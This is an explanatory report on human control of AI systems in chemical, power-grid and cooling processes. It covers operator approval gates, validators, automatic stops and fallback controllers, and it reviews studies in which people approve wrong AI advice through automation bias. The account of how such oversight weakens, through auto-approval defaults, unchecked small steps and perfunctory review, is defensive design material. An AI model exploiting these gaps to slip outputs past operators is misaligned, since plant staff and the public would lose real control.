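# Control of AI systems in safety-relevant processes: operator approval, interruption and automatic stopping

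## The process, the AI system and the controls on it

Some industrial plants now use AI systems to advise on or directly adjust processes that can injure people or damage equipment, such as those in chemical reactors, power plants and large cooling systems. To keep the outputs of these systems within safe limits, plant owners can require an operator to approve each output before it takes effect. They can also let the operator overrule the AI system or remove it from the process while it is running, or build the system so that it disengages automatically when its inputs are unfamiliar or its predictions too uncertain. These controls add to the fixed checks and shutdown systems that plants had long before machine learning.

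### How a process runs without AI

One example of a safety-relevant process is a chemical reaction that gives off heat inside a steel vessel. Coolant flows through a jacket around the vessel and carries the heat away. If it carries away too little, the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat, and in the worst case the vessel bursts. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. An ordinary controller reads one of these measurements and adjusts a valve or a pump to keep that measurement near a target value, called the setpoint. For a chiller, for example, the setpoint is the temperature of the chilled water it has to produce (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

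The commonest ordinary controller is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). For a cooling valve its rule is

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e(t) dt + K_D · de(t)/dt

where u is the opening of the valve and e is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to the speed at which the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants K for each valve. Nothing in the rule tests whether the setpoint itself is sensible. A PID controller holds a dangerous setpoint as steadily as a safe one, and so most of the power over the process lies with whoever, or whatever, chooses the setpoints.

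The operator, who runs the process from the control room and is responsible for it during a shift, makes many of these choices. Conventional programs make the rest. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations determines which machines run and at what setpoints.

When a measurement drifts too far, an alarm signals the operator to act. If nobody acts, or the action fails, and the process reaches a hard limit, a separate protective system called the safety trip shuts it down. Engineers normally give the safety trip its own sensors and valves so that a fault in the ordinary controllers cannot disable it. The shutdown should leave the process in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

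A process is safety-relevant when a wrong action in it can do physical harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, uses "safety" in this sense. Its examples are systems that deliver chemical agents, operate a dam, treat wastewater or direct road traffic. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury to people, so cooling a data centre, where a wrong action would most likely damage servers, is also safety-relevant.

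### Where an AI system can sit

In advisory mode, the AI system recommends an action and a person carries it out, while in direct control its outputs take effect without a person approving each one. Two Japanese projects in the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) illustrate the difference. The summary is by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which brings together Japan's industry, fire and labour authorities.

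Yokogawa Electric and the chemical company JSR developed an AI system for a distillation column. Conventional automation already ran most of the plant, but operators still manually controlled the parts that outside disturbances easily upset. The system, which learned by trial and error on a simulator, calculates operating values that save energy, and the operator judges from experience whether to use them. The oil refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks designed a system that sends its operating values directly to the plant. They limited its outputs to a range that is safe for the equipment and required a warning, "this is an unknown field", whenever the plant moves outside the conditions in the training data. They aimed to make it rare for the system to classify unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

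An AI system can act at different levels of a control system, regardless of who approves its outputs. It may only choose setpoints and leave the valves to PID controllers. Luo and colleagues built a system of this sort with the building-management company Trane. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements from a chiller plant and sends back up to 12 setpoints and on/off commands. The building's management system then runs its safety checks on them and can alter a command before any machine acts on it. At a lower level, according to CISA and its partners, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, belong mostly in the business networks above the plant, and the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".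 In general, the agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and making sure that any process with AI in it can return to traditional automation or manual operation.

An approval gate is the strictest form of that human involvement: each output waits until an operator accepts, changes or rejects it. Without a gate, the operator can still override the system by replacing an output with another value while the system keeps running. Interruption goes further and ends the AI system's control of the process. In an automatic stop, the AI system or a monitor attached to it withdraws the system's control without an operator. This can happen, for instance, when sensor readings leave the historical range, the region of input values that the system's training and test data covered. The Trane system had an automatic stop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*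 (2026) describes how control returned to the Sequence of Operations whenever no available action was safe. The Sequence of Operations thus served as the fallback controller, the conventional controller that takes over when the AI system stops.

### The layers around the AI system

The same Japanese council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), written for refineries and chemical plants, include a diagram that organizes these pieces. It distinguishes four things that people often confuse.

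The machine-learning component takes in plant data and produces an output. A separate piece of software or hardware, which the council calls an external safety mechanism, runs alongside it with its own input. This mechanism monitors the component's output and uses fixed logic to limit or overwrite it. If the output leaves a set range or contradicts the result of another system, the mechanism blocks it. The council requires that engineers be able to assess the mechanism with the established methods for safety software, so in practice it must use ordinary rules rather than a second learned model.

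Human involvement in the final decision has three possible levels. The component's result may go directly into operation, it may always require a person's confirmation, or it may be only supplementary information that a person uses to make the decision. The external safety mechanism stays in place in all three cases.

The last controls are the safety systems that are independent of the AI system, such as alarms and interlocks (automatic locks that block or shut down equipment under set conditions). They use a third input, the state of the plant, and respond to it regardless of what the AI system received, calculated or put out. An external safety mechanism can therefore catch a bad output before it affects the plant, while a safety trip can act only after the temperature or pressure has changed. However, the trip also catches dangers unrelated to the AI system, such as a failed pump.

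The council sets lower requirements for the machine-learning component when a person confirms its results. It does this through a scale of safety levels, which also depend on the worst harm a misjudgment could cause. The lower requirements rely on that person catching errors, but the guidelines include no measure of how many errors people in that position catch. They also expressly exclude the procedures and manuals of the staff responsible for safety.

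### An imaginary reactor

A numerical example with an imaginary reactor, the jacketed vessel described above, shows the effect of each control. The AI system proposes a new coolant setpoint every five minutes and must keep the reactor at or below 160 °C. The reaction yields more product per hour at higher temperatures, so the most profitable setpoints bring the vessel close to the limit.

| Quantity | Value |
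|---|---|
| Proposals | one every 5 minutes, 288 a day, 105,120 a year |
| Highest temperature the AI system may allow | 160 °C |
| Alarm | 165 °C |
| Safety trip | 175 °C |
| Dangerous proposals (assumed) | 1 in 10,000, about 10.5 a year |

A dangerous proposal here means a setpoint that would raise the reactor above 160 °C if it took effect and nothing corrected it. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is assumed to keep the arithmetic simple and is not based on plant records. At that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous proposal on an ordinary day is under 3 per cent, but the expected number over a year is 105,120 ÷ 10,000, or about 10.5, which is about one every five weeks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.9999^8,640, about 58 per cent. Real errors probably cluster, because a change in the raw material or a faulty sensor would spoil many proposals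 in a row. Clustering does not change the yearly average, but it concentrates the errors on bad days separated by long quiet periods.

This plant has all four parts of the Japanese diagram. The machine-learning component is the AI system. The external safety mechanism is a validator, a separate program that checks each proposed setpoint against fixed rules or a simulation. The human is the operator, and the independent safety systems are the alarm and the trip. The fallback controller is a PID loop with a fixed, cautious coolant setpoint.

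The other controls have to stop most of the dangerous proposals before the trip is needed. If all 10.5 dangerous proposals in a year took the reactor to 175 °C, and the trip failed once in every hundred demands, the plant would shut down about ten times a year and the reactor would pass its hard limit about once in nine and a half years (10.5 × 0.01 = 0.105 a year). That is far too often for a vessel that can burst.

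### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved early from advisory mode to direct control and described the change publicly. In 2016 DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced that machine learning had cut Google's data-centre cooling bill by 40 per cent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the 2016 system made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment rather than less. They also told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in multiple data centres, under the operators' supervision. Google thus dropped step-by-step approval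 because of the workload, and Gamble and Gao report no finding that the vetting had been unnecessary.

Every five minutes, the direct system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperatures. The system picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints and sends it from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again before any equipment moves. An operator who had to approve every change would make 288 decisions a day, the same number as in the imaginary reactor.

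Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, and most of them have a counterpart among the controls described above.

| Google's mechanism | Kind of control |
|---|---|
| Estimates of uncertainty, which rule out actions with low confidence | limit on the AI system's own outputs |
| Two-layer verification, against constraints that the operators defined and then against those of the local control system | fixed checks |
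| Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints | monitor for an automatic stop |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation | automatic stop |
| Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes | handover |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | fallback controller |
| Human override at any time, with priority over AI actions | override and interruption |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | supporting condition |

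Google also narrowed the range within which the system could optimise, accepting smaller energy savings, and intended to widen the range as the technology matured. The account describes the design of the protection but gives little evidence of its performance, with no figures on how often the failover acted or how often operators left AI control. The system found ways of running the plant that surprised operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual. An operator who sees such an action for the first time has little experience to check it against.

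Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling improved by 12 per cent when direct control began and by around 30 per cent nine months later, compared with the plant's record before AI control. This comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Luo and colleagues used a stricter design at their two sites, where the AI system and the conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days. They found savings of 9 per cent on a university campus and 13 per cent in a mixed-use building. The buildings and equipment were different from Google's, so these results do not refute Google's. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) points out more generally that the industry's reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

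There is no good public evidence that Google's 2018 system still runs, or that Google has switched it off. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in the present tense as deployed across the company's global fleet since 2016, but cited no source. Gamble and Gao had claimed in 2018 only that it operated in multiple data centres. Google's web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the fleet's power usage effectiveness for 2025 as 1.09, meaning that cooling and other overheads add 9 per cent to the energy that the computers use. The page does not mention AI-controlled cooling, and a data centre could reach that figure without it. The type of AI is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns from the measured results of actions) similar to the one in Google's data centres,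 but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the Google case as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms it.

The approach has moved into commercial products. Jim Gao, co-author of the 2018 account, led DeepMind's energy group, which Data Phoenix describes as defunct, and later co-founded Phaidra, which sells autonomous cooling control. In a press release, Phaidra (2026) claims that its AI agent sends setpoints directly to the liquid-cooling units of working data centres, and that it cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID controllers. According to the company, those controllers respond only after the coolant has warmed, which takes three to five minutes, whereas the agent responds to the rise in electrical power in under ten seconds. These figures come from the seller, but if they are roughly right, no operator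 could approve each command before it took effect.

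## Operator approval before an AI output takes effect

Google gave up step-by-step approval in its data centres because of the workload, so designers of approval gates have to plan for the operator's time as well as for dangerous outputs.

### From proposal to log

Suppose that at 14:00 the AI system on the imaginary reactor proposes to raise the coolant setpoint from 120 to 122 °C. The proposal must be in a form that a program can check. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework of AI agents for handling faults in chemical processes, an agent may submit at most three commands at a time, with a written justification. It can change the target of a control loop within a fixed range, change the feed rate or start a standby pump, but it cannot alter protection thresholds or bypass the safety trip. The plant can carry out a command that passes the format check, but the command may not help. In the reactor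 example, the validator therefore tests the setpoint against its own rules before the operator sees it.

The operator then needs to see the present and proposed setpoints, the reactor temperature the AI system predicts, the margin to 160 °C and the reason for the change. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, recommends judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. The display should also separate the two, because the AI system may be right that the raw material has become less reactive and still propose too much heat.

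A good display also lets the operator test the proposal. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration for power grids in which the operator sees a ranked list of switching actions and can simulate the power flows for each one before choosing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) proposes also having operators enter their own actions to compare with the recommended ones, and alerting them when the system recommends an action they have not seen before.

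The operator can accept, change or reject the proposed setpoint. A changed value should go back through the validator, because the operator might mistype 122 as 132. A rejection leaves the old setpoint in place. If the software requires a written reason for a rejection but not for an acceptance, accepting is easier.

The next proposal arrives at 14:05, so this one has to expire before then, say at 14:04. Any time the AI system spends calculating reduces the operator's four minutes. In the grid demonstration, producing recommendations took less than a second.

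At 14:03 the operator accepts. The AI system based its proposal on the state of the reactor three minutes earlier, so the gate needs a second check before it sends the command. For every measurement x on which the proposal depends, the gate requires

|x(approval) − x(proposal)| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that engineers set for that measurement. If the reactor was at 156.0 °C at 14:00 and has reached 158.5 °C by 14:03, and δ is 1 °C, the gate cancels the approval and requests a new proposal. Someone may also have changed the process by hand in the meantime. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), which describes a language-model agent on a commercial air-drying plant, includes a check for this. Before any command takes effect, a fixed program tests whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently sent a command to the plant. It then applies limits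 on the size of each step and on the total change per hour, and enforces a waiting time between changes.

If all checks pass, the gate sends the setpoint to the PID controller and confirms that the controller has adopted it. The log should record the proposal, the readings behind it, what the operator saw, the decision, how long the decision took and the value that took effect. CISA and its partners advise logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator could not tell whether the operator chose a setpoint or only approved the AI's proposal.

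### Workload and catch rate

At one minute per proposal, reviewing 288 proposals takes 4.8 hours a day. That is a fifth of each operator's shift at the console, with other work interrupted every five minutes. One minute is enough to read the display but hardly enough to run a simulation. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 14.4 hours a day.

The benefit depends on the catch rate c, the share of dangerous proposals that the operator rejects or corrects. With N proposals a year, of which a share p are dangerous, the number that get through is

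N · p · (1 − c)

For the reactor, N · p is about 10.5. The last column of the table again assumes that every dangerous proposal that takes effect brings the reactor to 175 °C and that the safety trip fails once in a hundred demands.

| Catch rate | Dangerous proposals approved per year | Reactor passes its hard limit once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent (no gate) | 10.5 | 9.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 | 19 years |
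| 90 per cent | 1.05 | 95 years |
| 99 per cent | 0.1 | 950 years |

An operator who catches 90 per cent of dangerous proposals thus lets about one a year through, while one who catches half lets through about five. Both do the same 4.8 hours of work a day, but the second operator only halves the risk.

These averages can mislead because errors cluster. If an operator and the AI system rely on the same faulty thermometer, the operator will probably approve every bad proposal that results from it. With a catch rate of 90 per cent over several years, operators could have caught every error in most episodes and none in a few.

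Operators also reject safe proposals. If they reject 1 per cent of them, they make about 1,050 needless rejections a year, against nine or ten correct ones. Each needless rejection loses only a little yield, but more than 99 in 100 rejections will prove unnecessary, and the operator and the plant manager will both notice. CISA and its partners recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones when judging an AI system's results. The same comparison applies to operators, and even a careful one looks overcautious because so few proposals are unsafe.

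How thoroughly the operator reviews each proposal also affects how good the AI system has to be. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) distinguishes a suggestion mode, in which a dispatcher judges every output, from an approval mode, in which a person validates a recommendation without reconstructing the reasoning behind it. In suggestion mode, the system only has to do better than the dispatcher would alone. The paper's working requirements for approval mode are 90 per cent task success, weighted by how critical each task is, and 85 per cent correctness in the sequence of steps. They are meant to keep validation from becoming perfunctory. A one-minute review of a reactor setpoint counts as approval, but a 90 per cent standard would be far too lax there, because the operator would face 29 wrong proposals a day if one in ten were wrong.

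### Approving only large changes

A plant can reduce the operator's work by requiring approval only for changes above a set size. Assume, for illustration, that only coolant setpoint changes of more than 2 °C need approval, and that these make up a tenth of all proposals and include 70 per cent of the dangerous ones. The operator then reviews about 29 proposals a day, which takes 29 minutes instead of 4.8 hours.

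Of the 10.5 dangerous proposals a year, about 7.4 are large and 3.2 are small. An operator who reviews only the large ones and catches 90 per cent of them misses about 0.7 a year. All the small ones take effect without review, so about 3.9 dangerous proposals get through in total. That is nearly four times as many as would get through if the operator reviewed every proposal and still caught 90 per cent. However, an operator with 288 decisions a day may not achieve that rate. On these assumptions, reviewing everything is safer only if the operator catches more than 63 per cent of dangerous proposals under the full load.

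Three kinds of small change can still be dangerous:

- Steps that add up. Twelve increases of 0.5 °C raise the coolant by 6 °C in an hour, and none of them reaches the threshold.
- Small steps close to the limit. When the reactor is at 159.5 °C, an increase of 1 °C in the coolant may be enough to take it past 160 °C, and the most profitable setpoints keep it in this region.
- No step at all. If a new batch of raw material gives off more heat, a proposal to leave the coolant setpoint where it is can be the dangerous one, although the change is zero.

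The hourly and cumulative limits in *Narrow and Deep* restrict how far successive steps can add up. An approval gate could do the same by measuring each change from the last setpoint an operator approved. For small steps near the 160 °C limit, the threshold for approval should depend on the predicted margin to that limit instead of the size of the change. A proposal to change nothing will stay below any threshold based on size, so it requires either the margin test or a full review at fixed intervals.

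### What silence means

An operator may not respond to an approval request because they are on the telephone, dealing with a leaking pump or away from the console. Each kind of gate then applies a default.

| Variant | If the operator does not answer |
|---|---|
| Approval of every output | The old setpoint stays |
| Approval above a set size | Large changes lapse; small ones take effect anyway |
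| Execution unless vetoed | The new setpoint takes effect |
| Approval by two people | The old setpoint stays, even if one of them has approved |
| Approval of a plan | An unapproved plan does not start; an approved one continues |

The default for unanswered proposals matters most when the operator is busiest, and trouble in the plant can both occupy the operator and corrupt the AI system's inputs. Suppose the operator looks at only half the proposals in time and catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones among them. If unanswered proposals are rejected, about 0.5 dangerous proposals a year take effect, and some 52,000 proposals expire unread. If they are approved automatically, 5.8 dangerous proposals a year take effect, about eleven times as many for the same amount of operator work.

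Keeping the old setpoint is not always safe, though. If the reaction speeds up and the operator does not respond to the AI system's proposal for more cooling, the reactor stays too warm. A plant could require approval for proposals to reduce cooling but let proposals to increase it take effect unless the operator vetoes them. A chemist would still need to judge whether this arrangement suits the reaction, because in some reactions overcooling lets unreacted material build up and later react all at once.

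Two people approving the same proposal may miss the same dangers, because they share a control room and usually a screen. If each independently caught 90 per cent of dangerous proposals, one would get through about every ten years, but if the second person catches only half of what the first has missed, one gets through every two years. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applied its framework for human oversight to a hiring process with two designated overseers and identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Two approvers also double the work, to 9.6 person-hours a day on the reactor, so the method suits rare and large decisions better than routine setpoints.

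An operator who approves a plan decides once about a whole sequence of actions. An eight-hour plan for the reactor would contain 96 setpoints, and reviewing three plans a day at twenty minutes each would take an hour. The operator has time to think, but one mistaken approval can let through 96 bad setpoints. The plan therefore has to state the conditions it depends on, such as a range for raw material quality, and stop when the process no longer meets them.

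TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses plan approval in its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that looks for ways to reconnect lines within substations so that less power flows through overloaded lines. The first version covers nine substations and uses fast calculation and optimisation; machine learning may be added later. Each plan specifies the network's configuration for every time step of the next day. The evening before, operators compare the plans in a table that marks high line loadings in yellow and red, and they decide which plan to use. The search uses an approximate calculation, but the loadings in the table come from the simulator that the control room already uses.

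The software could produce 20 to 30 plans for each day. Viebahn and colleagues feared that a new set every day would overload the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. TenneT therefore deployed a fixed shortlist. The software recalculates the effects of these plans every day, but developers and operators revise the list less often, for example once a month. Much of the checking therefore happens outside the shift, when it doesn't have to be finished within minutes. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They also note that day-ahead data usually contain errors, but they leave checking the plans against real-time data to later versions. The first version therefore lacks a second check like the one described for the reactor.

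### What the operator needs

Gaube and colleagues list what people need to oversee an AI system. The relevant information must be available to them, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time they have. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates only an illusion of control if it gives people the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

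For the reactor, the most important of these is information that does not come from the AI system. If a thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the AI system calculates from the wrong value, and a display of its inputs and a simulation that starts from the same reading will both repeat the error. The operator needs a second thermometer on separate wiring, or the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the jacket, from which an engineer can work out how much heat the reaction gives off. CISA and its partners similarly recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

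The time an operator needs to review a proposal depends on the operator's competence. An operator who has often run the reactor by hand may see within a minute that a setpoint is too high for the present batch. A newcomer would need to run a simulation to reach the same conclusion, so the approval gate would have to allow time for it or send the newcomer fewer proposals.

Operators' authority must include the right to refuse without penalty. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, point out that showing operators how uncertain a system is does no good if they cannot act on it. Formal permission may not be enough either. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly over examining them critically. On the reactor, a rejection usually reduces yield, which the plant can measure, while the accident it may have prevented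 does not appear in the accounts. Operators will soon approve everything if their manager questions every lost kilogram.

### Acceptance rates in practice

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, removed the approval step, much as Google did. Its AI tool recommended which reserve power to activate when generation and consumption did not match. According to Swissgrid (2026), control-room staff hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time and partly because they doubted that a machine could do better than they could with decades of practice. The company's stated aim was to make the usage rate as high as possible, and it brought in interns to help. That aim was a poor incentive for operators who were also supposed to reject bad recommendations. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot that activates the reserves without approval, though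 operators still check its results regularly. Swissgrid gives no figures for how often operators had followed or rejected the recommendations.

Much of the recent AI work in process plants is still at the advisory stage. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes a trial in Port Arthur, Texas, for the console operators of a unit that cracks heavy oil. A test of predicting steam disturbances ran for a year from May 2025, and guidance on alarms started in January 2026.

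Published acceptance rates are rare, and the clearest one comes from a vendor. *Enline* (2026), a page by the European electricity industry association Eurelectric about a product of the company Enline, claims that grid operators accept 70 to 85 per cent of the product's recommendations and take 40 to 65 per cent less time to decide. It names no grid and gives no sample size or method. Operators would accept good recommendations often and quickly, but they would also do so if they had stopped checking them.

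Imubit's *Energy transition in process industries*, also a vendor's text, advises plants to track the share of recommendations that operators adopt and treats a rising share as a sign of accuracy and trust. This number is nearly useless for safety. On the imaginary reactor, an operator who rejected only the dangerous proposals would accept 99.99 per cent, and one who approved everything without looking would accept 100 per cent. To tell them apart, the plant would have to know which proposals were dangerous. It could, for instance, insert errors into a simulator exercise and count how many the operator catches.

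## Why operators approve wrong outputs

An approval gate protects the reactor only if the operator rejects dangerous proposals. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often accepted wrong advice even though the evidence against it was on their screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary.

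Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a rise in the coolant setpoint to 122 °C although the coolant leaving the jacket is already unusually warm. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a new batch of raw material that gives off more heat than usual.

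### Students at simulated controls

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. It appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, because Aviation Today's (2000) account of their article gives the same number of students and the same two-group design. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, students had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

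Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The aid still raised the average score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it was right about the other 88 events. Judging by the averages, students with the aid responded correctly to about 5.6 of the twelve events where it failed, compared with about 11.8 for students without it. Advice can therefore improve the overall result while making people much worse at the cases where it fails, which are the reason a plant installs an approval gate.

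Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a task closer to control-room work. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups each had a different aid: the first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated, which worked much like an approval gate, carried out those actions as soon as the student confirmed them.

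While the diagnoses were correct, students with an aid ordered the right repair nearly every time, and students without one did so 91 per cent of the time. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them to check every one. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. The acceptance rates for the three aids were 43, 50 and 36 per cent, which is no more variation than chance would produce in groups this small. If operators of the imaginary reactor also caught 57 per cent of wrong advice, they would approve about 4.5 of its 10.5 dangerous proposals a year.

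Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The students who noticed the error spent longer on each reading than they had before. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that they looked at the numbers without taking them in. An approval gate that only records whether the operator opened the right screens would have recorded these eleven reviews as thorough.

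### Professionals with AI advice

Medicine has the best recent evidence on professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed them made-up ratings, presented as suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so part of the drop could be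 due to harder images.

A British study from 2026 filled that gap for errors of omission. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool missed 14 cancers in the test set. Readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers alone but 39 per cent with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when they had the tool.

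False alarms did less harm. On healthy cases the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right more often with the tool than without it (39 against 21 per cent). The suspicion scores beside the marks may have helped, since in one published example they were only 10 and 35 per cent. The study was a pilot with few readers, but it suggests that operators may be more easily misled when an AI system fails to flag a problem than when it gives a false warning.

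Physicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice from language models. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training on AI and its weaknesses, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points averaged over all six cases. If it arose only in the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 28 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, which suggests an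 even larger effect on those who read the wrong advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

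| Source | Participants | Correct advice | Wrong or missing advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students, flight simulator | 94 per cent of events handled correctly | 65 per cent of wrong instructions followed; 41 per cent of unannounced events missed | 82 per cent of events handled correctly; 3 per cent of the same unannounced events missed |
| Manzey and colleagues | 56 students, simulated process control | nearly 100 per cent correct | 57 per cent correct | 93 per cent correct on the same fault |
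| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 80 to 82 per cent correct | 20 to 46 per cent correct | not tested |
| AuntMinnie | 10 mammography readers | – | 39 per cent of cancers found | 71 per cent of the same cancers found |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | score of 84.9 per cent | score of 73.3 per cent with half the advice wrong | not tested |

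Other studies found weaker effects. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 assessments include those with correct advice, so this rate is not comparable with the 43 per cent in the life-support simulation. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists giving a second opinion were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial under real working conditions, the notes showed no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments.

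How often operators in a chemical plant would catch wrong outputs therefore remains uncertain. Even in simulated process control, the share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent in earlier experiments reviewed by Manzey and colleagues. Public data on working plant operators are scarce. According to NRC (2022), a report by the US nuclear regulator, much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which one group of participants works with AI suggestions and another without. Experimenters could use a simulator like this to measure the share of errors that operators catch, by making some of the suggestions wrong and recruiting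 working operators.

### Why people defer

Long runs of correct advice are one reason operators approve wrong outputs. Manzey and colleagues suggest that each correct diagnosis raises trust in the aid, people who trust it check less, and nothing bad happens when they do, so checking less could become a habit. Their second experiment, with 88 students, found that a failure of the aid affected behaviour more strongly than its successes did. In the earlier experiments, students who had never seen the aid fail were also more likely to accept a diagnosis without verifying it properly. Operators of a very reliable system rarely see it fail. If five operators share the reactor's console equally, each reviews about 21,000 proposals a year, of which about two are dangerous. The students in the life-support simulation had seen only 18 correct diagnoses and some practice runs.

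People can follow a system without believing that it is reliable. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Telling operators that an AI system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from approving wrong outputs.

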